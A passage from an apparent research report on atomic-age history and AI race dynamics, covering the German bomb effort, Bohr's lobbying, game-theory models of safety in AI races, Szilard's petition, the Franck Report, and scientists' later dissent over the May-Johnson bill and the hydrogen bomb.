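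Some of the Soviet programme's other sites were in closed cities that did not appear on most maps. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that its scientists said fear of American progress had led them to put speed ahead of safety. Yet President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stock. Many Soviet officials assumed that the American programme had gone secret, as theirs had. Inspections might have corrected them, but the 1972 convention did not provide for any.

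### Germany had stopped racing

The German army concluded early in 1942 that its physicists could not build a bomb in time to affect the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues that June and asked about atomic weapons. Speer says in his memoirs that he dropped the idea of a bomb that autumn, after the physicists told him not to count on one for three or four years. Work continued on a small scale, mainly towards a reactor.

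The German work went slowly. Ord points out that the teams mostly arranged uranium in layers, although Szilard had realised in 1939 that lumps spaced in a lattice work better. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, more than two years after Fermi had achieved one. The Germans also seem to have overlooked the need for fast neutrons in a bomb.

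The Allies knew very little of this. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and America seem not to have spied much on the German programme before the invasion of France, given that fear of Germany drove their own programmes. Early in 1944, American intelligence still thought German work might have reached an advanced stage.

Groves sent a mission called Alsos behind the advancing armies to find out. Its commander, Boris Pash, had earlier investigated Oppenheimer, and its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, was a Dutch-born physicist. In Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit found papers belonging to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. They showed that Germany had no bomb and was still trying to build a working reactor. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer it was wonderful that the Americans would not need to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if the Americans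 had such a weapon, they would use it.

By then the case for the project no longer depended on the German threat. Its planners were already considering Japanese targets, and about half of its total cost was spent in 1944, so the plants were close to producing what the country had paid for. Because the Alsos findings were secret, few of the many scientists who had joined out of fear of Hitler learned that the danger had passed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who heard that Germany had given up its bomb project, left Los Alamos that winter.

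Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. He could not have known that in 1939, and even a perfect spy in Speer's office in 1942 could not have guaranteed that Germany would never change its mind. The case for racing Germany was therefore reasonable when Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, but much weaker after Strasbourg.

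### Bohr's case for telling Stalin

Niels Bohr believed that science had to be open and stand above national disputes. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and saw the work at Los Alamos, and in 1944 he tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. He expected Soviet scientists to build their own anyway. He thought that telling Stalin early, without giving him designs, might let the Allies begin negotiating international control while the three countries were still partners. He also expected Stalin to see the bomb as a threat and start an arms race if he first learned of it from its use. The Franck Report made much the same prediction a year later.

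Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and dismissed the idea. According to Ord, he opposed any public concession, especially to the Soviets. Bohr's friendship with Kapitsa, who had written to invite him to Moscow, made Churchill more suspicious. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when he saw Bohr in August, and Ord says Bohr convinced him. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb strictly secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Either Bohr had not convinced Roosevelt, or Churchill had changed Roosevelt's mind.

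Churchill had a serious argument for secrecy. The most valuable secret at that point was that a great power considered the bomb worth building, and telling Stalin would have given this away in exchange for a promise that nobody could check. But Stalin had already learned this from his spies, so Ord concludes that the Allies would have lost little by telling him. Ord is unsure whether doing so would have prevented the Cold War, or whether it would have been wise given what the Allies knew in 1944.

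Through the same spies, Stalin also knew that his allies were hiding the weapon from him. By early 1945 his agents had reported that Britain and America were buying up the world's uranium. Frankness might have removed that grievance, but it is much less clear that Stalin would have let foreign inspectors into Soviet factories, which any serious system of control would have needed. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. By then, less than two weeks before Hiroshima, it was too late to test Bohr's proposal.

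### A model in which knowledge adds danger

Bohr assumed that openness would make an arms race less dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to argue that it can do the opposite. They imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and gave the race four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which falls anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with equal probability.
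- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

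Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5. Suppose first that neither knows its own capability or the other's. At a safety level of 0.75, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75 to it, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects balance, so both teams choose 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

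If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. A weak team accepts the risk because it will otherwise lose. The stronger team wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If it had known only its own capability, the risk would have been 40%. But with capabilities of 1.4 and 0.3, the leader chooses complete safety, whereas it would have run a 30% risk if it had known only its own capability. Public knowledge therefore lowers the risk when the gap is wide and raises it when the gap is narrow. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk in this example is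 52%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The last row is an exception to the main result, since public knowledge can be slightly safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this in the body of their paper, but in the abstract they state without qualification that danger rises as teams learn more. They also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement. Lowering enmity makes the race safer in every column of the table, and it was closer to what Bohr wanted than publishing everyone's position.

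### When luck matters more

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, so Emery-Xu and colleagues added a variable, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 55% when *m* is 1 and about 88% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, their result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

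With this addition, public information is riskier than private information only in very decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, it becomes riskier once *m* rises above about 6. Close rivals who can see each other still cut corners, but they gain much less from it when luck plays a large part, so they soon become more careful as *m* falls. States that cannot see each other adjust more slowly because the weaker ones keep gambling. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then relies partly on the other's caution and is less careful itself.

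The paper illustrates private information with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have helped, but none of the models' three cases covers a successful bluff, because they allow states to be ignorant but not deceived.

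Emery-Xu and colleagues also contrast the public space race with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a regional race. But they date the Sverdlovsk release to 1982, present a remark Einstein made in 1947 as a letter to Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier, and describe South Africa's simple uranium bombs as thermonuclear. These mistakes do not affect the mathematics, but they are a reason to treat the historical cases as illustrations of it rather than tests.

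In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that some people try to catch up when they are behind, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state that knows it is far behind to give up and develop safely. However, volunteers in a game are a poor stand-in for governments.

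The German case fits neither model well. After Strasbourg, the United States knew it had an enormous lead over Germany. In both models, such a lead would allow the leader to be very careful. But Los Alamos kept to its schedule because Japan, which had no comparable programme to race against, had replaced Germany as the target. Neither model allows a team to reconsider whether it should still be building the technology.

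They also don't include the effect of racing on secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would probably make developers more secretive and make public debate about the dangers harder. Fear of Germany had a similar effect on the Manhattan Project.

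## What did the atomic scientists' protests of 1945 achieve?

The scientists who objected in 1945 did not delay the bombing of Japan or change its targets. Most of their documents reached officials below President Truman but not Truman himself. The best known, Leo Szilard's petition, reached the Secretary of War's office five days before Hiroshima and went into a secret file. But several of Truman's advisers had already heard the main arguments, and two of them had made one of those arguments themselves.

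### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

Szilard had once thought the bomb needed to be used. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush to speed up the work, reasoning that the public would not understand atomic weapons, or accept the sacrifices that peace required, unless somebody used them in the current war. By March 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the danger to the United States itself. He warned that an enemy would not need aircraft, because agents could smuggle bombs in along the coast and drive them into cities by truck. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the letter lay unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on 12 April.

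Szilard then tried to see Truman but got an appointment instead with James Byrnes, who had real influence over Truman and would soon be secretary of state. Szilard went in late May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Chicago laboratory, and argued for an international agreement to control atomic energy, but failed to persuade Byrnes. By Szilard's account, Byrnes was worried about the Soviet hold on Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". On 1 June, Byrnes proposed that the Interim Committee recommend using the bomb as soon as possible.

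### The Franck Report

On 2 June Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff about the Interim Committee. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* says he reported the committee's findings, but Byers thinks he left out that it would advise immediate use of the bomb. The Franck Report, which followed, fits Byers's version better, because it treats the bomb's use as an open question and expresses the hope that the committee's existence meant the government had recognised the political problems.

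James Franck, a refugee from Germany who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, chaired the group of seven that wrote the report. Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg were members, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the writing. They finished on 11 June.

They first argued that the American monopoly could not last. Within ten years, they wrote, other countries might have bombs that weighed less than a ton and could each destroy more than ten square miles of a city. The United States would be unusually vulnerable, because so much of its population and industry was in a few metropolitan areas. Its long-term safety therefore depended on an international agreement to control the weapons.

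The Franck Report then argued that a surprise attack on Japan would damage the chances of such an agreement. Russia, neutral countries and even close allies would be shocked, and would find it hard to trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it and then proposed that everyone give it up. An arms race would follow. Franck's group expected only a small military benefit from the attack, since the first bombs would be inefficient and ordinary bombing would already have burned Tokyo and other large cities.

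They therefore proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance. The United States could then use the bomb on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum, if its allies and the American public approved.

Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the demonstration proposed in the Franck Report was meant to prepare for arms control. Stimson's Scientific Panel instead considered whether a demonstration to the Japanese government would end the war, and rejected the idea on 16 June. The panel's answer may have been right, but it did not address the report's main argument.

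The forecast about the monopoly proved correct in 1949. It is much less clear whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race, because Stalin already knew about the American programme.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a note criticising the report for omitting two arguments: that using the bomb might save lives, and that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Byers says the report did discuss both. The second was close to what Szilard had told Bush in 1944.

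Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Compton's note assured him that the Scientific Panel would consider it and reply within days, so he had little reason to read it himself. The Interim Committee then sided with the panel on 21 June. Rabinowitch later remembered feeling that the Chicago scientists were surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", because they could write or travel to Washington but never got a reaction.

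### Ralph Bard's memorandum

Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, was the only member of the Interim Committee to dissent from its advice. On 27 June he sent a memorandum to Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, opposing the use of the bomb without first warning Japan or trying to obtain its surrender through diplomacy.

Bard also met the president. The fullest account of what happened to these protests is *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by Howard Gest, a microbiologist who had worked at Oak Ridge during the war. The paper quotes the historian Alice Kimball Smith, who says that Bard left his post on 1 July and got an interview at the White House. He told Truman that the Navy had already blockaded Japan and that an invasion would be unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the invasion carefully. Smith does not mention a warning, so it is unclear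 whether Bard raised that in person.

His written dissent apparently reached Truman too. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 magazine article by Knebel and Bailey based on newly declassified files, lists it among the few opposing statements that seem to have done so. Another was a letter from O. C. Brewster, who had worked on producing material for the bomb and wrote that it "must not be permitted to exist on earth".

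### Two versions of the petition

Early that summer the Army stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. Szilard guessed from this that a test was near and drafted a petition to Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), is dated 3 July and gathered 59 signatures in Chicago. He never submitted it because he hoped a milder text would attract more support.

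In the early draft, Szilard called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. He asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", but said the United States might have to re-examine its position if Japan refused to surrender after hearing the terms.

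In the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard dropped the passages about annihilation and ruthlessness. He added a warning that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers also had the bomb, and wrote that the country's lead carried an "obligation of restraint". He also replaced the request not to use the bomb for now with conditions for using it. Truman should not use it unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then he should decide in the light of the moral responsibilities involved.

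Officials could have claimed that the Potsdam Declaration met the first condition, since Japan did not accept its terms. But the petitioners could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough, because they left out the emperor's future.

Seventy people in Chicago signed the final version, from Bartky and the physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Only two of the Franck Report's seven writers signed, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor. Franck and Seaborg were among the five who did not.

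### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Szilard also sent the first version to colleagues at the other sites. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small but thought it important for scientists to go on record against the bomb on moral grounds. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by speaking, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

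Wigner took a copy of the Chicago petition to Oak Ridge. Gest, who signed there, counted 67 names under a local text that, unlike the original, asked for a demonstration of the bomb before its unrestricted use. According to the journalist Peter Wyden, military authorities stopped the collection of signatures, and a colonel reprimanded Wigner because the document hinted that the bomb was nearly ready. Counting a separate petition of 13 July, Gest estimated that about 150 people had signed one version or another.

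Nobody collected signatures for the petition at Los Alamos. Szilard had written to Edward Teller, who consulted Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer told him that leaders in Washington were already considering the question and that scientists should stay out of it. Wyden says Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found only that Oppenheimer had talked Teller out of circulating it. Teller later said he regretted taking this advice, but the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer at the time.

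The petition might have struggled at Los Alamos anyway. The Chicago scientists had largely finished their work and had time to think about its consequences, while those at Los Alamos were rushing to assemble the bombs. Byers cites an interview in which Richard Feynman said, with some regret, that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

### The Chicago poll

While Szilard was revising his petition, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945) explains in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope.

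| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
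| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The 150 voters are often said to have come from a staff of about 250. Daniels reported that roughly two-thirds took part, which would put the total nearer 225, excluding two units he left out. One reproduction of his memo dates the ballot to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Historians usually date it to Thursday 12 July, so the 18 is probably a copying error.

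The second option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could mean exploding a bomb over empty land, or dropping one on a naval base or even a city and then pausing. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, took it as support for an attack. He added the first two options and later wrote that 61% had favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third options in 1960 and reported that 72% had wanted a demonstration first. Both totals include the 69 people who chose the second option, and nobody had asked them which meaning they intended.

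Of the other voters, 58 chose one of the last three options and 23 chose immediate military use. This suggests more support for restraint than Nichols admitted, but the section chiefs had chosen whom to ask, so the poll is not a reliable measure of opinion. The ballot also left out the petition's central request, to publish the surrender terms before any use of the bomb.

### From Compton's office to a secret file

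Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but colleagues pressed him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton in an envelope on 19 July and asked that only the person authorised to open the president's mail open it. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July, the day General Handy signed the order to bomb. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August.

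In his covering letter, Nichols recommended sending the petitions to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help confine scientists with political ideas to approved channels. He also claimed that, contrary to Szilard's hopes, the papers generally supported the existing plans, citing the poll results for the first two options.

Harrison put everything in the secret file. Captain Gordon Arneson, who had kept the Interim Committee's records, explained why in a memo of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was out of the country. Arneson described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war", although the final version allowed its use under certain conditions.

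Truman was still in Europe, but Stimson was probably back. Gest writes in one place that Stimson was still abroad on 1 August and in another that he had returned on 30 July. If the second date is right, Harrison could have shown him the petition, but there is no sign that he did. When Gest later examined the file, he found Szilard's envelope roughly torn open, with no official mark of receipt.

### The surveillance of Szilard

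Groves had distrusted Szilard since 1942. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* says that in October of that year Groves drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. A hasty telegram from Compton stopped him sending it. Szilard had complained loudly about compartmentalisation and thought that scientists should run the project.

Security officers followed Szilard and found very little. Spartacus Educational's *Leo Szilard* quotes a June 1943 report that noted his fondness for delicacies and frequent purchases in delicatessens. Security officials suggested ending the surveillance that month. Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. A spy could work this way, but by that reasoning no amount of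 innocent behaviour could clear a suspect.

Groves again sought evidence against Szilard on 4 July 1945, the date on Szilard's covering letter about the risks of protest. He wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and Szilard's former employer at Oxford, to ask what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed secrets. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security was "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had refused to answer a technical question.

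After the war, the laboratory at Argonne refused Szilard a job, largely because of Groves's influence. Somebody also drew up two lists of the petition's signers, probably in late 1945 and late 1946, that marked each person "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents, reasonably suspects that officials used them to retaliate, but the lists do not record what happened to the people on them.

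### Keeping the petition secret

Soon after the bombings, Szilard told the Manhattan District that he meant to declassify the petition himself and publish it. An officer telephoned to say that Groves wanted it reclassified as Secret. Szilard asked for a written explanation and received a three-page letter, also stamped Secret. The officer guessed that Groves's reason was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that could have slowed its work.

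By Szilard's account, the Army was protecting its reputation, since the petition contained no technical information beyond what the Smyth Report had already revealed. Stamps on Szilard's own copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* show that it was declassified on 23 July 1957. Gest gives September 1958, the date of a Pentagon directive cited on the covering letter, so the two dates may refer to different copies.

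The Franck Report came out much sooner. Rabinowitch asked for its release in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he edited, printed it that May with some passages censored.

### The case against the petitioners

Most of the petitioners knew little about the war in the Pacific. They had not seen the invasion plans and could not weigh a delay against the deaths it might cause. Knebel and Bailey report that General Marshall expected 31,000 casualties in the first month of an invasion and that Stimson feared as many as a million Americans killed or wounded if Japan fought to the end. An official who took even the lower estimate seriously had reason to resist anything that might prolong the war.

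A demonstration would also have had practical problems. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across. The light would have peaked after about a second and a half and mostly faded within eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting damage for others to inspect. They think a forest near Tokyo might have worked better, because the blast would have flattened and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. It is unknown whether this would have persuaded Japan's leaders, though the Scientific Panel could not think of a demonstration that would.

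Szilard later doubted that a demonstration was the real issue. In 1960 he said that forcing the end of a war by threatening violence was just as immoral as using it, and that the United States should have negotiated. This position was closer to his petition, which asked for published terms, than to the Franck Report, which he had also signed.

### Why did the protests fail?

Officials blocked some of the documents. An aide lied to Franck about Stimson's whereabouts, Groves kept the petition for a week, and Harrison filed it. The Scientific Panel was supposed to give scientists another way to be heard, but of its four members, Compton disagreed with the Franck Report and Oppenheimer discouraged the petition. Obstruction cannot explain the whole failure, though, because Szilard spoke to Byrnes and Bard spoke to Truman.

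The petition was certainly too late. By 17 July the committees had chosen their targets, and the test had succeeded the day before. Gest signed without seriously believing it could stop the bombing and hoped only to keep the bomb away from inhabited cities. Earlier attempts did no better, though Niels Bohr had lobbied Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and Szilard had his memorandum ready in March 1945. Secrecy helped delay the protests. Young scientists in Chicago did not know that Franck and Szilard were already discussing these questions, and the Army had ordered the young scientists to meet only in twos and threes.

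The protests probably failed to change the decision because the people in charge knew most of the arguments and rejected them. Bush and James Conant had urged Stimson in September 1944 to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, either over enemy territory or in the United States. Eight months later, both sat on the committee that recommended an attack without warning. Marshall had proposed a warning, and Stimson had asked Truman to reassure Japan about its emperor. The petitioners were therefore asking for things that more influential people had already failed to get.

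But Truman does not seem to have learned how many of the bomb's builders objected. The petitions would have shown him about 150 names from two of the project's main sites, beyond the one official's view that Bard could give him. He might well have gone ahead anyway, since many of the signers were junior and none was responsible for ending the war.

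## Which other forms of dissent changed a programme, and at what price?

Scientists' private protests failed in the summer of 1945, but a few months later a public campaign helped to defeat the atomic energy bill that the US Army wanted. That campaign is the clearest case of dissent changing a nuclear programme. Other objectors resigned, gave official advice, appealed to a Soviet leader, refused work or leaked secrets, and none of them clearly stopped a weapon. The personal consequences of dissent ranged from almost nothing to eighteen years in prison.

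### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner that March at which Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Conversations with Niels Bohr also made him worry about an arms race.

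He stayed for another nine months. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he says he decided to leave in October 1944, when James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. That was a month before the Alsos mission found its evidence in Strasbourg, so either Chadwick had another source or Rotblat misremembered the date.

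When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file on him. Agents believed Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could show that some of the conversations in the file had never happened, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he learned in 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her at Belzec.

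Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and the United States did not let him back in until 1964, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The project lost one physicist, and because he was forbidden to explain why he had left, his colleagues could not learn from his example. He later asked some of them why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

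Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown has argued that he was partly pushed out. Wellerstein (2012) summarises the argument in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves disliked the idea of foreign scientists taking atomic knowledge home after the war, and he was quarrelling with the British over French physicists who wanted to return to Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist. Chadwick could make his own position easier by removing anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused British citizenship. This is compatible with Rotblat's account, since he may have wanted to leave while Chadwick had other reasons to let him go. Rotblat did not publish the story until 1985, and he said then that he had left out personal matters of some importance.

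After the war Joseph Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. He probably had far more influence through Pugwash than by resigning.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. The bill would have given sweeping powers over atomic research to a part-time commission, which could include serving military officers. The American Physical Society notes that people who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Groves, Bush and Conant all testified for the bill. Gosling writes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer considered it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The House Military Affairs Committee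 planned to finish its hearings in one day.

Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the bill would keep research under military control in peacetime. They visited members of Congress, wrote to them and talked to reporters, and in November they formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Some discussed breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Guilty Men*. The House committee reopened its hearings and began to revise the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

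Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December, according to the Department of Energy. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the armed forces to hold the weapons. But both houses passed a revised version, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which put full-time civilians in charge.

FAS's *Our History* calls the federation "instrumental" in this result, though a campaigning group can be expected to credit itself. But The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also credits the scientists with pressing the argument that the first bill gave the military too much power. They had important allies in White House officials, who disliked how little control the president would have had over the commission, and in the many senators who wanted a larger say for themselves. The scientists' own contribution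 was probably to delay the bill. Without their protests, the House committee might well have sent it forward in October, before the bill's other critics had organised.

The scientists had much less success on secrecy. The Act's penalties for violating its Restricted Data rules were harsher than those in the bill they had fought, and included death for the worst cases of disclosure intended to harm the country. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the final bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

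The campaigners had several advantages over the people who signed Szilard's petition. The bomb was no longer secret, so they could explain their objections to anyone. The bill was public and needed a majority in both houses. Members of Congress, hardly any of whom had known in July 1945 that the bomb existed, now wanted to hear from the people who had built it.

Nobody went to prison for lobbying, but some campaigners later came under suspicion. In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the new commission's chairman, and recommended removing employees whose loyalty was in doubt. Wellerstein guesses that Groves meant people such as Szilard. In 1948 a House committee called Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon on the bill, one of the weakest links in atomic security. Condon had also attracted suspicion for other reasons, including his foreign contacts.

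### Official advice against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act gave scientists a formal route to the government through the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super".

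The proposed hydrogen bomb would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the weapon's power was the difficulty of carrying it to a target. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Nobody could be sure a design would work without building and exploding it.

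Eight members met on 29 and 30 October. They recommended making more bomb fuel and more nuclear weapons for the battlefield, but all eight advised against an all-out effort on the Super. They wrote that its use would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. They argued that:

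- the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage, because a bomb of unlimited power might become a weapon of genocide
- an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one
- if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs
- holding back would set an example that might help to limit war

Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion in stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought a country that broke the pledge could not easily hide it for long, because American instruments would probably detect a test even without inspections.

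The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal (1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*) told Truman that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing it at that time. Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss preferred to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean thought that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly, and that a weapon able to destroy Moscow might deter an attack.

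In a paper published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the military arguments "decisively outweigh" any moral objections. They added that American restraint would not stop anyone else. McMahon, the scientists' ally in 1946, became one of their strongest opponents. In a letter that the State Department also published, he asked why the advisers found the Super especially horrifying if ordinary atomic bombs could do the same job. The objection was clever but not decisive, because a weapon can kill many more people without adding much to deterrence if the existing stockpile is already large enough to deter.

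Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Coffey recounts in *Building the hydrogen bomb* that Johnson took the Joint Chiefs' paper to Truman without going through the other two. When the three men met the president on 31 January 1950, he had already made up his mind and asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Truman had learned a few days earlier that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying, and History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had never had much doubt.

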